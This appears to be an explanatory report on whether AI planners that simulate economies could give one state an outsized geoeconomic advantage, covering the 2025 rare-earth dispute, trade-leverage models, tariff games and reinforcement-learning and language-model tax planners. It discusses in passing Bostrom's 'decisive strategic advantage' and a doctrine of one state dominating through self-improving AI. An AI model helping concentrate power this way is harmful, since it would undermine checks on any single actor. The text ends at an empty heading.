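# AI Simulation of Geo-economic Strategy and the Risk of One State Gaining an Outsized Advantage

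## Economic power between states, and the claim that AI planning could upset it

Geoeconomics is the use of economic instruments such as tariffs, sanctions, export controls and investment for a state's political or security aims. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics* (Debaere, 2025) describes the field of the same name as a mix of economics and political science that studies how governments use economic strength to make foreigners do what they otherwise would not. States have competed this way for centuries, with people doing the planning. AI systems can now simulate parts of this competition and search for good moves, so a state with better systems might out-plan its rivals and gain power over them.

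### The contest over rare earths

The dispute between the United States and China over rare earths is a recent example of economic pressure between large states. Rare earths are a group of metals, a few of which go into the permanent magnets that car motors, wind turbines, data centres and weapons need. According to the International Energy Agency's commentary *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025), China mined around 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined about 91%. It makes 94% of the permanent magnets, up from about half two decades ago.

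In April 2025, as President Donald Trump announced tariffs on goods from around the world, China put export controls on seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply that month and the next. Many carmakers in the United States and Europe struggled to get magnets, and some cut production or closed factories for a time. European prices for some rare earths reached six times the Chinese price. Meanwhile, some American duties on Chinese goods climbed to 145%, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). On 9 October, China added five more elements and a range of processing equipment to its controls. It also announced that from December, goods made outside China would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese materials made up more than 0.1% of their value.

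Three weeks later Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and made a deal. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States dropped a threatened 100% tariff, cut another from 20% to 10% and rolled back an expansion of its curbs on Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025). The White House also announced that China would issue general licences, which would in effect lift the April controls. Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) reported instead that the April controls stayed in place, as a bargaining chip too valuable to give up.

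China and the United States are still bargaining, and their truce now runs to 10 January 2027. In late November 2026 China added two months to its suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. An analyst in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) pointed out that the general licensing rules and a ban on sales to the American military remain in place. A day after the extension, the United States proposed a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned that the rate could double.

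States can use several instruments to exert economic power. A tariff is a tax on imports, which hurts foreign sellers by making it harder for them to sell in the home market. An export control forbids a country's own firms to ship certain goods abroad, or requires them to ask permission first. Sanctions forbid dealings with particular countries, companies or people, and sometimes punish outsiders who keep dealing with them. Governments also screen foreign investment, direct their own investment abroad, and subsidise industries at home (industrial policy), often to depend less on their rivals.

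### Dependence and hubs

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) helps explain why a control on magnets weighed so much against tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars of goods. Few people noticed the book. *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* reports that it received one brief summary in a political science journal and hardly any citations, but credits Hirschman with inventing the field.

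Hirschman, who had watched Nazi Germany tie the smaller economies of south-eastern Europe to itself in the 1930s, argued that trade gives a state power in two ways. It brings in goods that make the state stronger, and it gives the state power over any partner that would suffer if the trade were broken off, which he called the influence effect. If a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 1% of the neighbour's imports, stopping the trade would cause a slump in the small country, while the large one would have to find another supplier. Economic leverage, in this sense, is the power one state has over another because cutting their economic ties would hurt the other more. The harm depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how easily it can buy or sell elsewhere, both of which economists have since learned to quantify.

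Even a small input can therefore matter, as a car assembly line stops without magnets. An input or service becomes a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that cutting it off causes damage that is hard to avoid. New rare-earth mines take around eight years on average, by the IEA's estimate, and hardly any industrial-scale refineries operate outside China.

In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that looking at dependence between pairs of countries misses the networks through which much of the world economy runs. These networks tend to grow lopsided, because newcomers join the hub that most others already use, which makes it more useful and attracts more newcomers. Businesses build these hubs to save money, but a state with legal authority over one can also use it to read what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others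 out (the "chokepoint effect").

Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under pressure from Washington, the European Union barred such services from dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister later made lifting sanctions the condition for a nuclear deal. Farrell and Newman argue that Iran would have turned to other financial partners if the Americans and Europeans had been able to close only their own markets, but that it had no comparable alternative once it lost access to SWIFT.

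A state can exploit a hub on its own soil only if it also has laws and agencies that can compel the hub's operators to comply. The United States could require American internet companies to hand over data, but it had no comparable means of making them cut other countries off. The theory also does not cover every market, since there may be no hub to control where many suppliers sell a simple commodity.

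In both accounts, economic pressure depends partly on information. A state has to know which of many thousands of inputs a rival cannot replace, which firms supply them and how the rival could retaliate. People would understandably want to use a computer to work this out.

### Better AI, a larger economy, better plans

Discussions of AI and national power often conflate having better AI, having a larger economy because of AI, and planning better because of AI, although a state can have one of these advantages without the others.

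A country with more capable AI models, or more computing power to run them, does not necessarily gain the most economically, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) explains. The United States and China lead in building the most advanced models, but the economic benefit also depends on how widely people use them, on the labour market and on public finances. Microsoft estimated that the United States ranked twenty-fourth by the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025. Taiwan and the Netherlands are not competing to build the best models, but they have leverage because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

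A larger economy gives a state more power even without clever strategy, because more foreigners want to sell there and the government has more to spend on subsidies, loans and stockpiles.

A state can also use AI to plan better, which is distinct from having better AI or a larger economy. It does this with an AI planner, a system that proposes or selects a sequence of policy moves, usually after testing them in a simulation. Better AI may improve planning, and better planning may enlarge the economy (or a larger economy may pay for the computers). But a country could also grow quickly because machines run its factories, while its trade ministry plans exactly as it did before. An outsider who saw only the growth might wrongly credit the planning.

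*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working example, a program that designs ways to change another country's policy from the inside. It was built at the University of Southern California with money from the US Army Research Office. Each scheme is a set of choices, such as whether the pressure runs through the government, private firms or civil society, who bears the cost, and how visible the scheme is to the target. In the model, the target's policy drifts towards what the sender wants until the target's government notices the scheme, works out who is behind it and starts to push back. The program tried 972 combinations and scored each one on how much compliance it produced, how soon, and how long the compliance lasted. Language models then wrote concrete policies to match designs of this kind.

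This is a modest example of the kind of planning at issue here. The researchers wrote a rule into the model for when a target begins to resist, rather than estimating it from past cases. A government can therefore learn from a high score how a scheme fares under their assumptions, but very little about how it would fare in a real country.

### Where the claim comes from

The general idea is older than today's AI systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that could make an AI system, or the project in control of it, very powerful. One was "strategizing", meaning planning, forecasting and analysis in pursuit of distant goals, including against intelligent opponents. He listed economic productivity separately, so he already distinguished planning well from producing a lot. His term for the most extreme outcome was "decisive strategic advantage",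 meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

Some people do expect AI to give one state such a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, so that a small lead widens until nobody can catch up. The leader would then use that lead to build weapons that defeat every defence. Their account includes the automation of industry, but not shrewd use of tariffs and export controls. The paper also describes people who expect AI to take over a great deal of human work and leave the contest between states much as it is.

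A closer precedent is a paper from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that AI will affect the balance of power partly through weapons but mainly through a few general functions of statecraft, namely scientific acceleration, situational awareness, planning, forecasting and the efficient use of resources. Changes in these functions would alter how well states can deter or use force, which resources make a country strong, and how well a government understands its rivals. They also argue that a state that can reliably think more moves ahead than its opponent could set traps the opponent cannot see.

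OpenAI sells systems that might do such planning, which is a reason for some caution, but the paper is more tentative than its subject might suggest. It draws on interviews with former officials, laboratory directors and economists, none of whom was confident of predicting what will happen. It leaves open the technical question of what would let AI surpass people at devising strategy and negotiating tactics, which bears on "the possibility of decisive advantage". The paper gives much less attention to economic rivalry than to military rivalry, so applying its argument to tariffs and minerals goes a step beyond it.

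### Five links

Applied to economic rivalry, the claim has five steps: AI simulates the rivalry well enough to be useful, the simulation makes planning faster or deeper, better plans bring real gains, the gains compound, and rivals respond by racing to get the same tools. Any one of these steps could fail even if the others held, and nobody has yet documented a state gaining an advantage over another in this way.

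A simulation might predict trade flows correctly but misjudge the politics. For example, it could predict how a magnet shortage would affect car production but not whether Beijing would cause one. Even an accurate simulation might add little to what people already know. When Washington proposed its new tariffs in November 2026, an analyst quoted in The Standard said they did not surprise China, because such moves had become a pattern before each summit. Slow government may also limit the benefit of faster planning. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on whether the institution can absorb it. Trade ministries may absorb it no faster than the military does.

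Good plans can also fail because there is too little time to carry them out. An American planner who in early 2024 foresaw China's April 2025 export controls could have stockpiled magnets, but could not have opened a mine in time.

Even if a state makes gains, they may not compound. Economic pressure gives the other side a reason to escape it, and the rare-earth controls made new mines and magnet plants outside China more urgent. In 2018, after the United States threatened to use SWIFT against Iran again, Germany's foreign minister began to discuss European payment channels, although it was unclear whether Europe could build them. A lead in AI can also shrink through diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to others. For gains to compound, the lead has to produce further gains faster than rivals can copy it or find a way around it. Researchers at RAND have modeled when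 an economic lead would do that.

Finally, rivals might negotiate, as Trump and Xi did in Busan, or decide that the tools are not worth the money. But a race could begin even if every earlier step in the argument fails, because a government only has to believe that its rival is planning better than it is.

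## How a state calculates its economic leverage over another

Before a government threatens to cut off a rival, it needs to know how much each side would lose. Hirschman saw that power comes from the gap between the two losses, but he could not compute either one. He and most of the scholars who followed him used the amount of trade between countries as a sign of dependence. This measure can be wrong because it does not show which goods a country could easily replace.

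### The cost of cutting trade

*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) computed both losses for every pair among 80 economies. It used a general equilibrium model, which lets all the world's industries adjust together to the break in trade, instead of adding up the goods that stop crossing one border.

The data come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which publishes a table of who sells what to whom. The 2022 table divides each economy into 50 industries. It shows, for instance, how much one country's steelmakers buy from another country's mines, and how much households and governments buy from each industry. The sales between industries alone fill about 9.8 million entries.

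Bhattathiripad and Veetil simulate a break in trade between two countries by cutting every sale between them by 90%, rather than 100%, because no embargo stops all trade. Buyers then look for the same input among the other suppliers they already use, in proportion to what they buy from each. Sellers look for customers in the same way. The researchers assume that 30% of the displaced trade finds no new partner. Prices stay fixed because the model covers only the short run.

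The shortages then spread, because a steelworks that is short of coal cannot make up for it with extra iron ore. It makes less steel, and its customers run short in turn. If Germany and Russia stopped trading, German steelmakers would lose Russian coal, and the Australian or Indonesian coal they turned to might also fall short because the mines there would be missing inputs of their own. The computer starts from the assumption that every supplier delivers in full, calculates what each can actually produce, feeds the shortfalls back in, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. Bhattathiripad and Veetil ran this calculation 3,160 times, once for each pair of countries.

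The calculation gives the share of its economic activity that each country would lose. Economic activity here means the total output of all industries, which counts steel once when it is produced and again in the value of the car that contains it, so the losses are not percentages of GDP.

Once the computer has traced the shortages, the state can calculate what each country would lose. Nobody replaces 27% of the trade (30% of 90%). A typical country loses 1.6 dollars of economic activity for each dollar of lost sales, and 2.7 dollars for each dollar of inputs it can no longer buy. A hypothetical small country sells its neighbour goods worth 10% of its economic activity and buys inputs worth another 10%. It would lose 0.27 × (10% × 1.6 + 10% × 2.7), or about 11.6% of its activity. If the neighbour's economy is twenty times as large and it also buys only inputs, the same trade equals 0.5% of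 its activity in each direction, and it would lose about 0.6%.

### Who could hurt whom

Many real pairs are about as lopsided as the invented one.

| More vulnerable side | Its loss | Other side | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 14.2% | Russia | 0.6% or less |
| Vietnam | 11.5% | China | 0.4% |
| Mexico | 10.9% | United States | 0.6% |
| Canada | 9.3% | United States | 1.0% |
| South Korea | 5.6% | China | 0.9% |
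| China | 1.4% | United States | 0.6% |

In the median pair, one country would lose 4.4 times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. The ratio is ten or more in nearly three pairs in ten, and only about one pair in seven is close to balanced. The United States is the stronger side against all 79 partners, and China is the stronger side against all except the United States.

Leverage depends mostly on size, because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. The larger economy has more leverage in 94% of pairs, but when it is no more than twice the size of the other, the smaller one has more leverage in 23% of pairs. For example, South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but its imports from Australia are mostly fuel and ores that its factories cannot do without. A break in trade would reduce Korea's economic activity by about 1.2% and Australia's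 by about 0.8%.

The trade balance has little bearing on which country has more leverage. The country with the surplus is the stronger side in 54% of pairs, little better than chance. The United States runs a large deficit with China, but each dollar of lost trade between them would reduce economic activity in China about two and a half times as much as in the United States. China would lose mainly because it would sell less, above all to American households, while the United States would lose mainly because its producers would lack inputs.

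The 30% figure is an assumption, and the estimated losses rise almost in proportion to it. When Bhattathiripad and Veetil varied this and their other assumptions, the stronger side stayed the same in at least 99% of pairs. A government can therefore trust the estimate of which state is stronger more than the estimated losses, although it needs to know the losses to judge whether a threat is big enough.

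The measure also fits most historical cases. In 32 of 36 decisions to start restricting trade in goods between 1998 and 2022, the side that moved first was the stronger one by this measure. The same was true of 170 of 185 cases in a larger database of sanctions. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the United States and China made 17 of the 36 decisions and are stronger than almost anyone they might target. The test also shows only who starts sanctions, not whether the sanctions achieve anything.

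The ranking is hard to reconcile with the rare-earth dispute of 2025, in which the United States, supposedly the stronger side, dropped a threatened tariff and rolled back curbs on Chinese companies. One likely reason is that the model has too few industries. It has only 50 and treats everything a country buys from one of them as interchangeable, so a carmaker that loses its magnets can substitute another product from the same broad category. The model also simulates a complete break in trade, while China withheld only a few goods. To find a chokepoint, a planner would need data on individual products and the firms that make them.

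### The tariff game

Governments usually restrict trade with tariffs rather than breaking it off entirely, and they have to decide how high to set them. The traditional rule is that the best tariff for a country that fears no retaliation is one divided by the elasticity of foreign export supply. This elasticity is the percentage by which foreigners reduce their exports when the price they receive falls by 1%. If it is 2, the best tariff is 50%, and if it is 10, 10%.

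The rule works because a large buyer affects prices. With an elasticity of 2, a country that imports 1% more of a good raises the foreign price by 0.5%, and it pays the higher price on everything it imports. An extra unit therefore costs the country one and a half times its price, but the importing firm pays only the price. A 50% tariff makes firms pay the full cost. They buy less, the foreign price drops, and foreigners in effect pay part of the tax. A small country cannot move world prices, so its best tariff under this rule is zero.

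Other countries can retaliate. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Each cell gives the change in national income for country A, then for country B.

| | B keeps tariffs low | B raises tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps tariffs low** | 0%, 0% | −4%, +2% |
| **A raises tariffs** | +2%, −4% | −3%, −3% |

A country's best reply is the choice that leaves it best off, given what the other does. If country B keeps its tariffs low, country A gains 2% by raising its own. If B raises its tariffs, A loses 3% by raising its own and 4% by keeping them low. Raising tariffs is therefore A's best reply in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both end up losing 3%, although neither would have lost anything if both had kept tariffs low. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone, so they have to make a deal to escape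 it.

Ossa (2014), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data*, applied this game to 2007 data on 33 farming and manufacturing industries in Brazil, China, the European Union, India, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world. A computer searched for the tariffs that would best serve each government, subject to equations for wages, prices and profits in every region. Ossa could not simply look up elasticities and apply the rule, because most countries have negotiated low tariffs, and the way foreigners respond to those does not reveal how they would respond to high ones. The governments in the model want national income, but they give extra weight to politically influential industries. Tariffs help them by making imports cheaper relative to exports, by moving profits from foreign firms to their own, and by protecting the influential industries.

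If nobody retaliated, governments' best tariffs would average 62%. The government that imposed them would gain 1.9% by its own measure of welfare, and the others would lose 0.7% on average. To find the outcome of a trade war, Ossa worked out each government's best tariffs against everyone else's, and repeated this until no government wanted to change. Tariffs then average 63%, no government gains, and the average loss is 2.9%. In a version where governments don't favour particular industries for political reasons, trade falls by more than half. Ossa points out that his tariffs are close to the 50% that historians usually report for the trade war of the 1930s.

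The best tariff depends heavily on how readily buyers switch between competing products. When Ossa raised his average estimate of this from 3.5 to 6.5, the typical best tariff fell from 57% to 25%, so a planner with a poor estimate could easily recommend a tariff twice as high as it should be. *Tariff Wars, Unemployment, and Top Incomes* (Dinopoulos, Heins and Unel, 2020) uses a different model, of four economies with unemployment and firms of varying productivity, and puts both the best tariff and the trade-war tariff at about 16%. Both studies found that no country wins a trade war, so that conclusion is firmer than any particular rate.

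The American duties of up to 145% in 2025 were more than twice Ossa's average. Rates that high can make sense as a threat, but hardly as a way to get cheaper imports.

### Joining threats together

*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives examples of economic leverage ranging from the Medici, whose bank gave them sway over the politics of Renaissance Italy, to the United States today, which can shut foreigners out of its financial markets. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that such power comes from the ability of a dominant state, or hegemon, to combine threats across largely unrelated relationships.

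Clayton and his co-authors start from the fact that courts often cannot enforce deals across borders, so a seller or lender has to rely on the other side's fear of losing future business. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government would gain 10 by defaulting on a foreign loan and lose only 8 by being cut off from later loans. Nobody will lend to it. Now suppose that the lender's country would also end trade worth 15 to the borrower. The borrower would then lose 23 by defaulting, so the loan is safe. If the loan is worth 6 to the borrower, the lender's country can demand political concessions that cost the borrower up to 6, and the borrower will still accept. They interpret China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines lending to poorer countries with trade, in this way.

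In the model, the hegemon never gains by leaving out a threat that it could combine with others. Its power over a target, called Micro-Power, is the largest cost the target will bear before it refuses the hegemon's demands. In the basic version, a target that refuses keeps trading as before, so the hegemon can ask for no more than the joint threat is worth to the target. In an extension, the hegemon can also cut off targets that refuse, which lets it ask for more.

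The hegemon can ask for actions instead of money. A European bank that stops financing Iran's trade may give up only a little profit, while the United States may value the result much more. A target considers only its own losses when it decides whether to comply, so the hegemon can gain more than the target gives up. Clayton and colleagues call the value of these actions to the hegemon its Macro-Power. One of their examples is the American campaign against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In their model, the equipment is more useful to each buyer when others use it too. By persuading some European buyers to drop it, the United States also made it less attractive to countries that it could not pressure directly.

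Calculating leverage helps a planner decide which industries to control. Some industries let a state make effective threats because many foreigners need their products and have poor substitutes, as with rare earths, oil and gas, or the dollar payment system. Others are worth influencing because changes in them spread widely, and some economists suggest finance, research and information technology as candidates.

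The main model has a single hegemon, and an appendix covers competition between several. The model also assumes that everyone has full information. The hegemon knows exactly how much each target will put up with, so, unlike real governments, it never asks for too much and never has to carry out a threat.

### When the target notices

Gurney and colleagues model the target as a government, firms and civil society, rather than the single decision-maker described so far, which compares costs and benefits. When the government discovers who is behind a scheme, it turns against the sender permanently and its capacity to resist doubles, but firms and civil society go on passing the pressure along. Everything the sender does raises the chance of discovery, and raises it faster if the scheme is easy to see. The sender can delay discovery but cannot avoid it for ever, so it has to choose between quick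 results and more time before it is discovered.

The researchers compare two schemes over 30 periods. In one, the sender offers citizens of the target country a guaranteed right to immigrate for a limited time, which puts pressure on the target's government because skilled people might leave. In the other, the sender offers the target's banks credit that gets cheaper as the country's regulations move closer to what the sender wants. The target's government will probably have discovered the immigration offer by period 13 and the credit by period 15, but the immigration offer still produces almost three times as much total compliance. It keeps about half of its peak effect, while the effect of the credit fades to almost nothing. This is partly because the target bears the burden of the immigration offer. The researchers assume that its government then has less say in the outcome, so a hostile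 government does less damage to the scheme.

These results rest on invented numbers, and even the best of the 972 designs moved the target less than a third of the way from full resistance to full compliance. The model also fits autocracies poorly, because firms and civil society there may have little independent influence. Modeling a response that changes over time is still useful to a planner, because a move that works in the first month may backfire in the sixth, and a calculation that assumes a fixed response would not show this.

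### What the models leave out

In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's model, 10% of the forbidden trade continues, regardless of the product or the countries involved. Real firms evade controls when it is profitable, for example by shipping goods through a third country or relabeling them. The more an embargo hurts, the more a buyer will offer for smuggled supplies, and a model with fixed prices cannot capture that incentive. Third countries may also openly replace the lost trade, as researchers have found with past sanctions, but Gurney and colleagues' model has no third countries.

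Substitutes are just as hard to predict. Bhattathiripad and Veetil assume that firms can turn only to their existing suppliers, and apply the same 30% to every product. But a firm may find a new supplier within weeks, redesign its product to need less of the missing input, or have no alternative for years. Often even the firm doesn't know which until the supply stops. A government planning an export control has to guess this about foreign firms, which have a strong incentive to keep what they know secret.

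The models are also a poor guide to how much economic loss a government will accept for a cause it cares about. India restricted trade with China in 2020, and Pakistan with India in 2019, although each stood to lose a much larger share of its economic activity than its opponent. Both restrictions followed a territorial or other political shock. In six of the nine retaliations that Bhattathiripad and Veetil counted, the weaker side retaliated against a stronger state or coalition. A planner who looked only at the losses would have expected these countries to give in.

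A target can also retaliate outside trade, for example by seizing a foreign company's assets, expelling diplomats, hacking a ministry or moving troops. Even within trade, the governments in Ossa's model can answer a tariff only with another tariff. A planner using the model in early 2025 could have tested thousands of American tariffs against China's best tariff response without including the possibility that China might withhold magnets.

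## How AI systems simulate economies and search for strategies

An AI planner has five parts: a description of the economy at one moment (the state), a list of permitted moves, a rule that turns moves into results, a score for those results, and a method of searching for moves that score well. A poor choice in any of them can spoil the plan. For example, the planner can prepare only for moves that its designers have included.

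### The parts of a planner

The state of a simulated economy includes figures such as prices, output and employment. Han, Li and colleagues explain in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) that it also has to cover what each household, company and bank owns, owes and expects, and the laws and market rules they act under. Expectations matter because they change behaviour. A carmaker that expects an export control may start stockpiling magnets months ahead, so two economies with identical prices and output can develop differently if expectations differ.

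Designers also decide which moves a simulation allows, for example whether a government can answer a tariff with an export control. More moves make the simulation more realistic but give the computer more to search through.

The rule for turning moves into results takes the state in one period and everyone's moves, and produces the state in the next. In Han and colleagues' version, households, companies and banks first update their expectations and then decide what to do. These decisions change their accounts, the market combines them into new prices and output, and in the most elaborate systems the laws may change too. The computer repeats this for as many quarters or years as the planner needs to look ahead. Designers can write the rule from economic theory, estimate it from data, or combine the two.

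Two planners that use the same simulation and search method can recommend opposite moves if they score outcomes differently. In a hypothetical example, two rival countries start with equal incomes. One move would raise the first country's income by 1% and its rival's by 2%, while another would lower the first country's income by 1% and its rival's by 5%. A planner that scores only the first country's income picks the first move. A planner that scores the first country's income minus its rival's picks the second, because that move leaves the country about 4 points ahead of its rival instead of 1 point behind.

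The simplest way to search is to test every option, as Gurney and colleagues did with their 972 designs. This quickly becomes impossible when a strategy involves a series of moves. A government with ten options each quarter can choose among 100 billion billion sequences over five years. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years, even without considering a rival's responses.

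### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning searches for a strategy without testing every sequence of moves. A program tries a move in the simulation, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well things went, and becomes a little more likely to repeat moves that led to high rewards. After thousands or millions of attempts, it has a rule for choosing a move in each situation. Researchers call this rule a policy, which here does not mean a law or public programme.

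Suppose that a program playing a government estimates that raising a tariff will gain it 2 points. It raises the tariff and gains 2 points that quarter, but loses 5 in the next, when the other country retaliates, for a total of −3. One bad result may be chance, so the program moves its estimate only a tenth of the way towards −3, from 2 to 1.5. After five such results the estimate is below zero, and the program starts to choose leaving the tariff alone. It has learned to avoid retaliation without anyone telling it that retaliation exists. It also has to try moves that look bad from time to time, or it would never correct an estimate that was too low.

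An economy can be in too many situations for a program to keep a separate estimate for each. Most programs therefore use a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which takes a description of the situation and gives a probability for each move. Training changes the weights, so what the program learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

An older method, dynamic programming, can find the best policy exactly, but it requires the probability of every possible result and has to work through every state repeatedly. Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator that it can run many times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) found that dynamic programming generally does as well or better on problems small enough for it, so reinforcement learning is mainly worth using on larger ones. Reinforcement learning is also less reliable,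 because small programming details can decide whether it works and it can settle on a poor policy without any sign that this has happened. A finance minister who got a strange recommendation from such a program would have no simple way to tell whether the plan was good or the training had failed.

### Taxes for simulated workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to design an income tax. The project began in 2020 at Salesforce Research, part of an American software company. The designers of later systems still compare their work with it.

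Earlier programs had learned games with fixed rules, such as Go, but in an economy people change their behaviour when the government changes its policy. Data on how people worked under old taxes may therefore not reliably predict how they will work under new ones. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Zheng and colleagues addressed it by letting the simulated workers learn at the same time as the planner.

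Their main simulation is a small world in which four or ten workers collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Workers gain reward from income and lose it through effort, and some earn more from building than others. A game lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner can observe trades but not how skilled each worker is. In one version, its score is equality multiplied by productivity, so making everyone equally poor would earn a low score.

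Training the workers and the planner at the same time is hard. If workers face high taxes before they have learned to earn anything, they learn to do nothing, and the planner then learns the wrong lesson about taxes. The researchers avoided this by phasing in the cost of effort and then the taxes. The planner also set random taxes at first, so the workers learned to respond to a wide range of rates before the planner began searching for good ones.

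Zheng and colleagues first checked the method on a simple economy in which each worker decides only once how much to work. For this economy, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax rates, based on the spread of incomes and on how strongly income responds to tax. The AI planner found almost the same rates by trial and error. In the larger simulation, equality multiplied by productivity was 12% higher under the planner's taxes than under the formula's with four workers, and 8.6% higher with ten.

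The formula fell short there because it assumes that workers do not affect one another. When the tax rate on the second-highest bracket rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorest workers earned less, although they never paid that rate. A planner that tests its taxes in a simulation automatically accounts for such side effects, as long as the simulation includes the trade that causes them.

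The workers also found a way around the taxes. High earners worked more in some years and less in others, so that more of their income was taxed at low rates. Nobody had programmed them to do this. A government might likewise use simulated companies to find loopholes in a sanction before imposing it, but it would find only the loopholes that the simulation allows. These workers, for example, could move income from one year to another but had no way to hide it.

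Zheng and colleagues warned against applying their results to the real world. In a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) called their work a proof of concept and did not endorse using it for actual policymaking.

### Planners made from language models

A language model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A program can use one as an agent by describing a situation in words and asking for a decision in a fixed format, such as a number of working hours. The program then carries out the decision in the simulation and includes the result in its next request. Unlike the workers in the AI Economist, which started from nothing, such an agent has already learned from text about taxes, trade and bargaining.

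*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a small language model to the tax problem. The model plays a hundred workers, whose earning power matches US census data. Each worker has a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old founder of a small technology company who resents high taxes. The same model also plays the planner, which proposes tax rates. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Each request to the planner lists the best taxes so far and their scores, and the planner uses this record to suggest something better, a method called in-context learning.

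The wording of the planner's instructions made a large difference. When they told it both to try new tax rates and to stick with rates that had worked, it reached 85% of the best possible score. Without the instruction to stick with them, it reached 63%. The time between tax changes also mattered. A planner that could change taxes every 8 steps reached only 62%, because the workers had not finished adjusting to one set of taxes when the next arrived. With 128 steps between changes, it reached 90%. A government that revised its tariffs every few weeks would have similar trouble working out which change had caused which effect.

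The planner's final taxes scored 93% higher than actual US tax rates. Karten and colleagues then tried small variations on them, the best of which scored 114% higher, so the language model had come close to the best taxes but had not found them. These scores measure the well-being of simulated workers, based partly on a language model's judgment of whether each worker was satisfied. They are not an estimate of how the taxes would affect Americans.

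In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar simulation with 50 households over 120 months. The language model's taxes did about as well as US rates and the Saez formula for the first 40 months, and better after that. The researchers attributed the later advantage partly to how readily the model revised its taxes as conditions changed.

None of these simulations includes a foreign country. The workers adapt to the planner's decisions but cannot retaliate with a tax of their own.

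### Test environments and economic world models

*EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets users assemble their own simulated economies, whereas most of these researchers built one small economy to study a single question. Users pick from 11 types of household, firm, bank and government, and choose what controls each one, such as reinforcement learning, a language model or a fixed rule. *EconGym* supplies the rules that connect them and can simulate up to 10,000 individuals.

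In a test on pensions in an ageing society, reinforcement learning did best at keeping the system sustainable, while language models did better on more human goals. AI guided by standard economic methods got the best results in complex tests, which suggests that a ministry with such tools would still need economists. The governments in the kit are a tax authority, a central bank and a pension authority, and none of the 25 sample problems involves competition between countries.

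In AI, a world model is an agent's internal model of its surroundings, which the agent can use to try out actions before taking them. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) built such a model of the American economy. They trained a neural network on household surveys from 2014 to 2018 to predict how people's spending and working hours change with their circumstances. For the rest of the economy, they used equations from EconGym, testing more than 500 settings to find the one that best reproduced the economy's path from 2015 to 2019.

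Mi and colleagues tested whether the world model helps with planning by comparing a language model that chose taxes directly with one that first tested candidate taxes in the world model. Testing them first raised simulated GDP in 2025 by 8.9%, and by 10.3% in a version with an epidemic. This is fairly direct evidence that a simulation can improve an AI system's plans, and the gain is large. But the GDP is simulated too, and practising in a simulation gives a planner an obvious advantage when its results are also measured in a simulation.

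Han and colleagues searched the literature published since 1950 for economic world models and found 737 papers that fit a broad definition. Most describe economies whose members follow fixed rules, learn by methods such as reinforcement learning, or run on language models. Very few let laws and institutions change during the simulation, and hardly any keep correcting it with new data from the real economy. A trade ministry would want both features, since rivals change their rules during a dispute, as China did in April and October 2025.

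A trade ministry would also have to simulate particular foreign governments and companies. A language model given only a label such as "Chinese trade ministry" may produce stereotyped behavior. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its simulated participants from dated public records, such as company filings, lobbying reports and past votes. Its running example is the October 2022 American export controls on advanced chips. Chipmakers lobbied to change the thresholds, allied countries rearranged their supplies, and China responded with its own controls.

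The system has to predict whom a measure will affect and whether it will help or harm them. A single language model with extra training on the records did this best. Splitting the job among many agents, each playing one participant, showed more clearly who might form a coalition and why, but it did not improve the predictions. Simulating officials who argue with one another may therefore look more realistic without being more accurate.

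### A trade war among six countries

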